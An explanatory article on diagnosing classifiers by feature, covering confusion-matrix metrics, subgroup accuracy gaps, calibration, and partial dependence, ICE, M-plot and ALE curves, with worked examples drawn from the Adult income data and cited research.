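# Partial dependence plots and subgroup dashboards: diagnosing a model's predictions, errors and confidence by feature

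## Why look at a model's performance one feature at a time?

Partial dependence plots and subgroup dashboards are tools for examining how a machine-learning model behaves on different kinds of cases. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature, a recorded property of the cases such as age, takes different values. A subgroup dashboard is an interactive display for comparing error rates across many groups of cases, such as women under 30. People who build or audit models use both because the usual summary, one accuracy figure for all cases, can look good while the model does badly on some of them. They can also measure whether the probabilities a model attaches to its answers are right for a given age, group or kind of input.

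Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier uses a case's recorded properties, called features, to assign it one of a fixed set of labels. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The features in this example are things like credit history and income. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, which are cases whose true label is already known. Developers keep back other cases with known labels as test data, because the model's score on its training examples would overstate how well it performs on new cases.

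Most classifiers produce a probability, and the developer picks a threshold that turns it into a label. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory Google course, describes a spam filter that gives one email a 99% probability of being spam and another 51%. At a threshold of 50%, both emails go to the spam folder, and at 95%, only the first does. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing some spam, the threshold should be high.

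Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the label it predicts. A spam probability of 75% means 75% confidence in "spam", and a spam probability of 10% means 90% confidence in "not spam". *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2023) defines confidence as the highest probability the model gives any label. With two labels, that definition assumes a threshold of 50% for choosing between them.

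### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier predicts whether each of 1,000 people earns over $50,000 a year, and 240 of them actually do. The label being tested for, here "high earner", is called "positive" even when it describes something bad. In a model of loan default, for example, the positive cases are the people who fail to pay. Each prediction falls into one of four categories.

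| | Truly a high earner | Truly not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "high earner" | 180 true positives | 80 false positives | 260 |
| Model answers "not" | 60 false negatives | 680 true negatives | 740 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The common performance measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (180 + 680) / 1,000 = 86%.
- Recall is the share of true positives among the people who really are high earners: 180 / 240 = 75%. Other names for it are sensitivity and true positive rate.
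- Precision is the share of "high earner" answers that are right: 180 / 260 = 69%.
- The false positive rate is the share of the people who are not high earners whom the model labels as high earners anyway: 80 / 760 = 10.5%.

All four metrics depend on the threshold. If the developer raises it, the model makes fewer positive predictions, so the false positive rate and recall fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises.

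Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. Google warns that where only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" scores 99% and is useless. In the income example, always predicting a low income scores 76% but finds no high earners. Medical data are often similarly lopsided. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images its accuracy was 87%, but its recall was only 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Their figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed the condition, so always answering "no" would have scored about 85%, nearly as much as the model.

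### What an overall figure leaves out

Now divide the 1,000 people into two groups. Group A has 800 members and the model is right about 90% of them. Group B has 200, and the model is right about 70%. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by size:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 72% + 14% = 86%.

So 86% is a correct figure for the whole test set, and it is true of neither group. One way of splitting the four counts between the groups gives this picture:

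| | Group A (800) | Group B (200) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| True negatives | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Precision | 80% | 33% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 25% | 11% |

Two thirds of the people in group B whom the model labels as high earners are not high earners. The model is less accurate for this group than a rule that labels everyone "not a high earner", which would be right 80% of the time because 160 of the 200 members are not high earners. The overall figures don't show this, and problems in smaller groups are even harder to see. If group B had 20 members instead of 200, and the model were right about 90% of the other 980 people, it could be wrong about all 20 and still score 88% overall.

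Real models have gaps of this kind. In the X-ray study, accuracy was 91% for patients up to the age of 60 and 84% for older ones. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the subgroup dashboard FairVis, cites a far larger gap, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found when they audited commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was close to 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women.

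Which group a model serves worse can depend on the measure. Bissoto and colleagues report lower accuracy for Black patients than for White patients, 83% against 87%. The model found 60% of the enlarged hearts among the Black patients and 43% among the White patients, but its false positive rate was also higher for the Black patients, at 11% against 6%. Besides splitting accuracy by group, somebody has to decide which mistakes matter, because a doctor who worries about missed disease and one who worries about needless follow-up would disagree about which group this model serves worse.

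An overall score weights each group by its share of the test data, which may not match its share of the people who will use the model. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied this problem in LMArena, a public ranking of AI chatbots in which users compare two answers and vote for the better one. Prompts about software and AI made up about 30% of the votes they studied, and the models ranked differently for different kinds of prompts. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a chatbot for legal work would be relying heavily on votes about software and AI.

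### Three different questions

Looking at a model feature by feature can mean asking any of these:

- What does the model predict as the feature changes?
- How often is the model right at each value of the feature?
- Does the model's confidence match how often it is right at each value?

These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others. In the income example, the model labels 200 of the 800 people in group A as high earners (25%) and 60 of the 200 in group B (30%). These rates are similar, but the model's accuracy differs between the groups by 20 percentage points. Running a model and recording its output is enough to show what it predicts, but checking how often it is right, or whether its confidence is justified, requires test data with known labels.

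A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a weather forecast: it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 70%. Similarly, if a classifier makes ten predictions with 70% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if seven are right and overconfident if only four are. A fully calibrated model's accuracy matches its confidence at every level.

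Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that answers "cat, 70%" to every picture is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the cats from the other animals. A classifier can also be as accurate as possible and still be badly calibrated, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, "heads" is the best guess on every toss. A model that always answers "heads, 100%" is therefore as accurate as possible, but its confidence is 40 percentage points too high.

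A model that is well calibrated overall can also be miscalibrated within a group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that calibration describes everyone who receives a given score, that it need not hold in subgroups, and that it establishes nothing about any one individual. Suppose the income model gave each of its 1,000 answers 86% confidence. It would be calibrated overall, since 86% of the answers are right. But it would be underconfident by 4 points in group A and overconfident by 16 points in group B, and a person relying on it in group B would have no warning.

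Partial dependence plots show what a model predicts, and dashboards such as FairVis show how often it is right. Kelly and Smyth observe that neither kind of tool had shown how a model's confidence compares with its accuracy as a feature varies, and their own work addresses this gap.

### The Adult Income data

The income question is a standard exercise in machine learning. It comes from a data set called Adult, Adult Income or Census Income, which papers on several of the tools use. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) uses it as the running example for a program that searches for groups on which a model fails. Kelly and Smyth tested model confidence on it, and Cabrera and colleagues included income prediction in their demonstrations of FairVis.

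The *Adult* dataset (1996), from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, has 48,842 records with 14 features each, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex, country of origin and hours worked per week. One feature, a survey weight, describes the Census Bureau's sampling more than the person. Barry Becker extracted the records from 1994 census data, keeping people over 16 who worked and had some income. The task is to predict whether a person's income is over $50,000 a year. UCI's codebook gives a fixed split of 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records, and reports that 23.93% of people have incomes over $50,000. A model that always answers "no" is therefore 76% accurate, and any accuracy figure on Adult should be compared with that baseline.

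The Adult data set has well-known weaknesses. People reported their own incomes, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of data sets used in fairness research, says respondents in household surveys tend to under-report what they earn. The review also calls the prediction task contrived, since it is hard to think of anyone who needs to guess from a person's education and marital status whether they earn over $50,000. Adult became popular anyway, partly because it records race, sex and age. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it.

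Ding and colleagues traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and found a less obvious problem with the income threshold. The threshold of $50,000 was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. About 24% of all people earned more than that, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A standard logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, correctly classifies about 85% of all people in Adult, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Those results are unusually good for groups on which models often do worse. The high threshold explains most of this, because answering "no" for everyone would already be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

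## How is a partial dependence plot made, and does it show performance?

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot, or PD plot, to help people understand models with too many inputs to draw. Most of the paper is about gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, but the plot works for any model that turns features into a number. A curve can show how a prediction depends on one feature, and a map can show two, but many models use more. A model of the Adult data, for example, can have 14 features. Friedman therefore proposed plotting one or two features at a time and averaging over the rest.

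Write f for the trained model, x for a value of the plotted feature and X_rest for all the other features. The partial dependence at x is

PD(x) = E[f(x, X_rest)].

E stands for an average over the other features as they occur in the whole population, and not only among cases where the plotted feature equals x. Nobody has data on the whole population, so in practice the average runs over the n cases in a data set:

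PD(x) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x, rest₁) + f(x, rest₂) + … + f(x, restₙ)].

Here rest₁ is everything recorded about the first case except the plotted feature.

### Computing a curve by hand

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, explain the procedure with age as the plotted feature:

1. Choose a grid of ages, such as 20, 30 and so on up to 80.
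2. Copy the data and change everyone's age to the first value in the grid, leaving their other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average its predictions. This gives one point on the curve.
4. Do the same for every other age in the grid, and join the points.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a person earns over $50,000. It starts at 10%, then adds 20 percentage points for a degree and 10 for working more than 40 hours a week. It also adds 20 points at age 45 and 10 at age 65, and doubles these age effects for people with a degree. The data set has four people, and the plot's grid has three ages.

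| Person | Real age | Degree | Over 40 hours | Prediction at 25 | Prediction at 45 | Prediction at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | yes | no | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Ben | 45 | no | yes | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Carla | 45 | yes | yes | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| David | 65 | no | no | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| **Average (PD)** | | | | **25%** | **55%** | **40%** |

The bottom row is the PD curve. It rises from 25% at age 25 to 55% at 45, then falls to 40% at 65. Only four of the twelve predictions are for people at their real ages. The other eight are for people who are not in the data, such as a 65-year-old Ana.

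The PD value at a given age can differ from the average prediction for people who really are that age. The PD value at 65 is 40%, but the model gives David, the only 65-year-old, 20%, partly because he has no degree and works shorter hours. Friedman considered plotting this kind of group average but decided against it because it mixes the effect of the plotted feature with the effects of features correlated with it. A PD plot avoids this mixing by averaging predictions for the same four people at every age. However, some of the altered rows describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and this becomes a serious problem when features are strongly correlated.

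The calculation is simple but can be slow, because each point on the curve takes a full pass over the data (*Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn). With the 16,281 test records of Adult and a grid of 50 ages, the model has to make about 814,000 predictions. For models made of decision trees, Friedman gave a shortcut that computes the average from the trees themselves. The choice of grid also matters a little. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, puts the grid points at quantiles of the feature, so they lie closer together where there are more cases.

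### ICE curves

Each person's row in the table can also be drawn as a curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) named an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It shows how the model's prediction for that person changes as one feature varies and the others stay the same. The PD curve is the average of all the ICE curves, so drawing both requires no extra predictions. Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each curve at the person's real value for the feature, so readers can see which part of the curve comes from real data.

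Between the ages of 25 and 45, Ana's and Carla's curves rise by 40 points, and Ben's and David's rise by 20. The PD curve, which is the average, rises by 30, which matches none of the four. If some curves rose and others fell, the average could be flat.

ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at one chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. When the curves are centred at age 25, Ana's and Carla's both have the values 0, 40 and 20, while Ben's and David's both have 0, 20 and 10. The four lines become two, showing that the effect of age in this model depends on whether the person has a degree. Statisticians call this an interaction between the two features.

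### Categories and pairs of features

Some features have categories instead of numbers. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, uses a model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day.

*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gets the value for summer by changing the season of every day in the data to summer and averaging the predictions. Doing this for each season gives the heights of four bars in a chart. The winter bar is clearly the lowest, and the spring bar is slightly lower than the other two.

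For two features, the grid consists of pairs of values, and the result is a heatmap or contour plot. Friedman used one on a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals. The two most influential inputs were gallium and zirconium. When either was at its lowest level, the prediction barely depended on the other, and as one rose, the effect of the other grew. Separate curves for gallium and zirconium could not have shown this. With more than two features, the averages are still easy to compute, but there is no good way to draw them.

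### When the curve is exactly right

A PD plot gives a complete account of a feature's role if the model is additive, meaning that its prediction is a sum of separate effects. Suppose

f(x, rest) = g(x) + h(rest),

where g is the effect of the plotted feature and h is the combined effect of all the others. Averaging over the cases gives

PD(x) = g(x) + average of h(rest).

The last term is the same for every x, so the PD curve equals g plus a constant. If the age effects in the income example did not double for people with a degree, the PD values would be 25%, 45% and 35%, which are the age effects of 0, 20 and 10 points plus a constant 25. Friedman showed that when the model is a product, g(x) × h(rest), the curve matches g up to a constant factor. Group averages have neither property unless the plotted feature is independent of the others.

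A model can be additive on one scale but not on another. Logistic regression adds up the features' effects on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a positive outcome, and then converts the total to a probability. A PD plot of the log-odds therefore recovers each feature's effect exactly, but a plot of the probabilities generally does not.

ICE curves are a useful check because they are all parallel in an additive model. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome was X₁² + X₂ plus random noise, and fitted a model that could learn an interaction between the two features. The ICE curves for X₁ were all nearly the same parabola at different heights, so the model had learned almost no interaction. The PD curve alone could not have shown this, because ICE curves with very different shapes can also average to a parabola.

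### Reading the curve as cause and effect

A partial dependence plot describes cause and effect inside the model, because it shows how much changing an input changes the output. The same relationship may not hold in the world. For example, a plot where predicted income rises with education doesn't establish that more education would raise people's incomes.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as one Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's formula, the back-door adjustment, is valid under two conditions. The plotted feature must not affect any of the other features. The other features must also block every "back-door path", which roughly means they account for everything that influences both the plotted feature and the outcome.

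Education in the Adult data meets neither condition. It affects a person's occupation and working hours, which are also features in the data. Parents' wealth probably influences both education and income, and Adult does not record it.

If the plotted feature affects other features, its PD plot leaves out any influence that runs through them. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that the plot shows only the "natural direct effect" on the prediction, which is the effect with all other features held at their observed values. In their invented example, parents' income P determines school funding, F = 2P³, and a graduate's starting salary is F − P², with random noise in both. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary. But it also raises funding, so the overall relationship is 2P³ − P², which rises once P is above one third. For a model that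 had learned these rules perfectly, the PD curve for parental income would slope downwards, although graduates with the richest parents would earn the most.

A real model may get even the direct effect wrong. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data from this example, and its PD curve for parental income went up where the true direct effect went down.

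Zhao and Hastie tried reading PD plots causally, using data on 506 areas of Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features include all the common causes of pollution and prices. Under these assumptions, the PD plots of three models suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from something the data did not record.

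They conclude that a causal reading requires an accurate model, enough knowledge of the subject to defend the back-door condition, and a suitable plot. The software provides only the plot. They recommend using PD plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### The true labels are not in the formula

A PD plot does not show whether the model's predictions are right. The formula for PD(x) uses the model and the features but not the true outcomes. The scikit-learn function that draws the plot takes a trained model and a table of features, and does not require labels.

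Training the model on different labels would usually produce a different curve, but once the model is fixed, changing the labels of the test data does not affect the curve.

Suppose Carla is the only one of the four people who earns over $50,000. With a threshold of 50%, the model labels only Carla a high earner, so it is right about all four people. If Ana were the high earner instead of Carla, the model would be wrong about both, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. The predictions in the table would not change, so the PD curve would still run through 25%, 55% and 40%.

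The same thing happens on a larger scale. The income model with 86% accuracy labelled 260 of 1,000 people as high earners, and 240 people really were. If somebody shuffles the true labels at random, about 24% of those 260 people will have the label "high earner", and about 76% of the other 740 will have the label "not". The expected accuracy is

0.26 × 24% + 0.74 × 76% ≈ 62%,

which is well below the 76% baseline. Recall drops from 75% to about 26%. The PD plot of every feature stays exactly the same.

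A sensible-looking curve is not evidence that a model is accurate. Padmanabhan and colleagues drew PD plots for a random forest that predicts heart disease from 11 features. The predicted risk rose steeply with one abnormality in patients' exercise heart tracings and levelled off at about 70%, broadly as a cardiologist would expect. They set aside no test data, and warn that agreement with medical knowledge does not make the model clinically valid.

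Partial dependence curves average a model's predictions and don't measure its performance. *The What-If Tool* (2019) nevertheless recommends the plots for checking "the relationship between a feature and model's performance". The paper is about a program that draws them for education and capital gains in the census data.

### Plotting loss against a feature

In *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) distinguish a feature's effect on the predictions from its importance for the model's performance. Measuring importance requires the true labels. They propose two plots that use the same altered data as PD and ICE plots but show changes in loss, a measure of how bad a prediction is. The loss might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

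For each case and each grid value, they compute

change in loss = loss with the feature set to the grid value − loss with its real value.

Plotting this for one case gives an individual conditional importance (ICI) curve, and averaging the ICI curves gives a partial importance (PI) curve. One run of the algorithm can produce both the PD and PI curves.

In the example with four people, the model starts with no mistakes. Changing everyone's age to 25 lowers Carla's prediction to 40%, so the model wrongly labels her "not". The error rate rises from 0 to 25%, which puts the PI curve at 25 points for age 25. The curve is also at 25 points for age 45, but there the model mislabels Ana, whose prediction rises to 70%. Swapping the true labels would change both figures.

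At each age, the PI curve measures how much the model's error increases when everyone is given that age, so it still does not show how well the model performs on people who really are that age. The curve is well above zero at 25, even though the model is right about Ana, the only real 25-year-old.

In a real example of this, Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest to predict house prices in the Boston housing data and tested it on 166 areas. The most important feature was the percentage of residents whom the data set classes as lower status, and its PI curve was highest at values below 10%. Scrambling this feature raised the squared error by an average of 32.0 across all the test areas. When they removed the areas where the real percentage was 10 or more, the average increase fell to 10.4. Much of the original increase had apparently come from giving poorer areas a low percentage,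 which makes the model misjudge their prices, rather than from difficulty with areas where the percentage really is low.

ICI curves can also identify unusual cases. For 18 of the 166 areas, the average change in loss was negative, so the model predicted them better with other areas' values than with their own.

Only a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each subgroup, shows how often the model is wrong about people who really are 25.

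### Plotting a fairness test against a feature

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) adapted the PD plot to find which features make a lending model treat men and women differently. To make their Fairness PD plot, they set one feature to the same value for every applicant and run the model, as in an ordinary PD plot. They then compute a statistical test of whether the model meets a chosen definition of fairness, rather than averaging the predictions. They repeat this for each value of the feature and plot the results.

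One of their definitions of fairness is statistical parity, under which the model approves the same share of women as of men. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the definition held. They reject the hypothesis that the model is fair if the p-value is below 5%.

They call a feature a "candidate variable" if the original model fails the test, but giving everyone the same value for that feature makes it pass for at least one choice of value. They reason that a model can treat men and women differently without having gender as an input, because other features, such as an applicant's income, sector and employment history, may reveal it in combination. Giving everyone the same value for one of these features can stop the combination from revealing gender.

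Hurlin and colleagues tried this on the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loans to 310 women and 690 men. One of their models, a decision tree that did not use gender, failed the test of statistical parity with a p-value of 0.0216. Six of its 14 features were candidates: the length of the loan, its purpose, credit history, savings, account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly correlated with gender and default, so a search for features that correlate with gender would probably have missed it.

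The plot also suggested a remedy. When they set the telephone feature to "none" for everyone, the p-value rose to 0.5195. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, barely changed, from 0.8393 to 0.8325. Retraining the model without a feature worked less well. The model retrained without credit history still failed the test, and the AUC of the one retrained without account status fell to 0.6727.

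A Fairness PD plot reflects whether predictions are correct only under some definitions of fairness. Statistical parity compares only approval rates, so shuffling the true labels would not change that version of the plot, just as it does not change an ordinary PD plot. Other definitions compare error rates between men and women, which requires data on who actually repaid. Hurlin and colleagues found the same six candidates when they used two of these definitions.

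These results call for caution, partly because Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans. Splitting the data would have left too few loans for some of the tests. A p-value above 5% is weak evidence that a model is fair, especially with only 310 women, and trying every value of 14 features gives a model many chances to pass by luck. The model also passed for a useless reason when they gave every applicant one particular account status. It then approved everyone, so approval no longer had anything to do with gender.

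## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

Features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. A PD plot does not account for correlation. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, another chapter of Christoph Molnar's book, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. To compute the PD curve for floor area at 30 square metres, the procedure sets every house's floor area to 30 square metres, even for houses with ten rooms, and averages the model's predictions.

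Extrapolation means predicting at combinations of feature values that the data do not contain. Some of these combinations are absurd, like the ten-room house of 30 square metres. Others are reasonable but happen to be missing, such as a large loft with a single room. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers the second kind the more important problem. Such a loft could come up for sale, and a model trained without similar homes may price it badly.

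### What models do where there are no data

Training fits a model to the cases in its data, so its predictions away from those cases depend largely on how that type of model works. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later journal version Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) examined two types of model using simulated data with two strongly correlated features, x₁ and x₂, where only x₁ affected the outcome.

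Each tree in a random forest divides the feature values into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. Every box contains some training cases, so a box that covers an empty region must also extend beyond it. In some trees, the cases in that box have x₁ values similar to those in the empty region, and in others they have similar x₂ values. The forest's predictions in the empty region therefore depend partly on x₂, and the PD plot makes x₂ look more important than it is.

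Neural networks fail less predictably. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than close to it. For both types of model, the ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

A model can perform well on the available data and still predict poorly for combinations of feature values missing from that data. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases with two features whose correlation was −0.9, and trained two random forests with different settings. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the training outcomes. Over a grid of feature values that included corners with no data, the mean squared error against the truth was 336 for one forest and 133 for the other, compared with 0.04 for a linear regression with the correct formula.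 When the features were uncorrelated, the forests' errors fell to 84 and 32.

### Averaging only over similar cases

One way to avoid extrapolation is to average the model's predictions only over cases that really have the plotted value, or one close to it. This gives an M-plot, short for "marginal plot":

M(x) = E[f(x, X_rest) | X = x].

X is the plotted feature, and the vertical bar means "among cases where". The PD formula has the same average without that condition.

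For the four people in the income example, the M-plot is at 30% for age 25 (Ana), 60% for age 45 (the average of Ben and Carla) and 20% for age 65 (David). It drops by 40 points between 45 and 65, although changing any one person's age from 45 to 65 lowers their prediction by at most 20 points. The rest of the drop comes from David's other features.

Friedman rejected such averages because they mix effects in this way. An M-plot can even show an effect for a feature that the model doesn't use. If a model priced houses by their number of rooms alone, its M-plot for floor area would still rise, because larger houses have more rooms.

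### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016) proposed a third curve, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, published in final form as Apley and Zhu (2020). Like an M-plot, an ALE plot uses cases near each feature value, but it averages changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves. To find the effect of floor area at about 30 square metres, for example, the method takes houses of roughly that size, runs the model with their floor areas all set to 31 square metres and then to 29, and averages the differences.

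The full procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature into bins. Apley puts the borders at quantiles, so each bin has about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in a bin, run the model with the feature at the bin's upper border and again at its lower border, leaving the other features alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first, and average these differences over the bin.
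3. Start at zero at the lowest border and add up the bin averages from left to right.
4. Centre the curve by subtracting a constant, so that its average over all the cases is zero.

As the bins become narrower, the differences turn into slopes and the sum turns into an integral:

ALE(x) = ∫ E[f′(z, X_rest) | X = z] dz − constant.

The integral runs from the feature's lowest value up to x, and f′ is the slope of the model's prediction as the plotted feature changes and the others stay fixed.

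Taking differences removes the neighbour's effect because it compares each case with itself. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂². For a case in a bin of x₁, the difference is

(upper + x₂²) − (lower + x₂²) = upper − lower.

The x₂² terms cancel, so the curve for x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1, however strongly the features are correlated.

Apley tested this on 200 simulated cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The PD curve of a decision tree with 100 leaves was much too high at low values of x₁, because it included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, which did not exist. The ALE curves were close to the truth for both features. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained a neural network on each of 50 new data sets. The networks predicted held-out cases about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their PD curves were too inaccurate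 to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time.

ALE plots are also quicker to compute, because they need only two predictions per case, regardless of the number of bins. For the 16,281 test records of Adult, that is about 33,000 predictions, compared with 814,000 for a PD plot with 50 grid points. But the feature's values must have an order, because the procedure adds up changes from left to right. For a feature such as season or occupation, somebody has to choose the order, and the choice affects the curve.

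ALE plots still use altered cases, but each one moves only as far as the borders of its bin. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to reduce or eliminate the remaining extrapolation, including restricted designs for ALE plots.

### One model, three curves

A small example shows how the three plots differ. The model is f = x₁·x₂, the two features are always equal, and x₁ is spread evenly between 1 and 3. Each curve is plotted against x₁, and v is the value of x₁ at which it is calculated.

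To compute the PD plot, we set x₁ to v in every case and keep x₂ at its real value. The average of x₂ is 2, so PD(v) = 2v.

For the M-plot, only the cases with x₁ = v count. They also have x₂ = v, so M(v) = v².

The ALE plot uses the slope of x₁·x₂ as x₁ changes, which is x₂. Among cases with x₁ = z, that slope is z. Adding up the slopes from 1 to v gives (v² − 1)/2, and centring then subtracts 5/3.

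Four cases are enough to check the ALE result by hand. Both features equal 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 in these cases, and the two bins run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Moving the first case from the lower to the upper border of its bin changes the prediction from 1 × 1.25 to 2 × 1.25, a difference of 1.25. The difference for the second case is 1.75, so the bin's average is 1.5. In the second bin, the differences are 2.25 and 2.75, and their average is 2.5. The uncentred curve therefore goes from 0 to 1.5 to 4, matching the formula.

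| v | PD: 2v | M-plot: v² | ALE before centring: (v² − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

The M-plot rises by 8, twice as much as the ALE curve. As v increases, x₁ and x₂ both increase, and each contributes half of the rise. The M-plot shows the whole rise as an effect of x₁, and an M-plot for x₂ would show it all as an effect of x₂.

The PD and ALE curves both rise by 4 as x₁ goes from 1 to 3, but for different reasons. With x₂ held fixed, that change in x₁ would raise the prediction by 2 for a case with x₂ = 1 and by 6 for a case with x₂ = 3. The PD curve averages such changes over all the cases. The ALE curve adds up small changes from different cases, first those with x₁ near 1, then those with slightly higher x₁, and so on. It therefore does not show what would happen to any one case that moved from 1 to 3. Molnar's chapter warns against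 reading it that way when features are strongly correlated.

Extrapolation does no harm in this example, because the formula x₁·x₂ is taken to be right everywhere. But the data could not confirm that. Models that predict x₁² or x₂² would give exactly the same answers for every case in which the features are equal:

| Model | PD | M-plot | ALE before centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 2v | v² | (v² − 1)/2 |
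| x₁² | v² | v² | v² − 1 |
| x₂² | 13/3 (flat) | v² | 0 (flat) |

The M-plot cannot distinguish the three models, because it uses only real cases. The PD and ALE plots can, but only by changing x₁ without changing x₂, which never happens in the data. Both plots correctly describe how each model uses x₁, but there is no way to check which model is right. When features are this closely related, it makes more sense to study the effect of changing them together.

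### The case for PD plots

Apley and Grömping agree that M-plots are unsuitable for isolating one feature's effect, and that PD and ALE plots both recover the effects in an additive model. They disagree about interactions between correlated features.

Grömping's main example is a model that predicts

200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂,

where the average of x₁ is 10 and the average of x₂ is 50. With x₁ at its average, each extra unit of x₂ adds −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 to the prediction. The PD plot for x₂ is a straight line with that slope, whatever the correlation between the features. The ALE plot is straight only if they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, its slope goes from about −0.2 where x₂ is 30 to about 1.2 where x₂ is 70. At −0.9, the slopes are reversed.

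The model is the same each time, and only the data used for the plot have changed. Grömping finds it counter-intuitive that the ALE curve for x₂ includes part of an interaction with x₁, and calls ALE plots "defective" for this reason. In models of this form, the squared term in the ALE curve is exactly half that in the M-plot, as in the x₁·x₂ example. Grömping therefore regards ALE as a milder version of a method that everyone rejects, and PD as the only one of the three that makes conceptual sense.

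Apley had anticipated the objection. Suppose again that the model is x₁·x₂, but both features follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. The PD plot for x₁ is flat at zero because x₂ averages zero. By Apley's definition, the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, although the 2016 paper gives twice that. If ρ is close to 1, cases with a positive x₁ usually have a positive x₂ too, so raising x₁ raises their predictions. Cases with a negative x₁ usually have a negative x₂, so raising x₁ lowers theirs. This pattern appears as a U shape in the ALE curve but is not visible in the PD plot. Still, Apley considers the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret either curve without also looking at the interaction.

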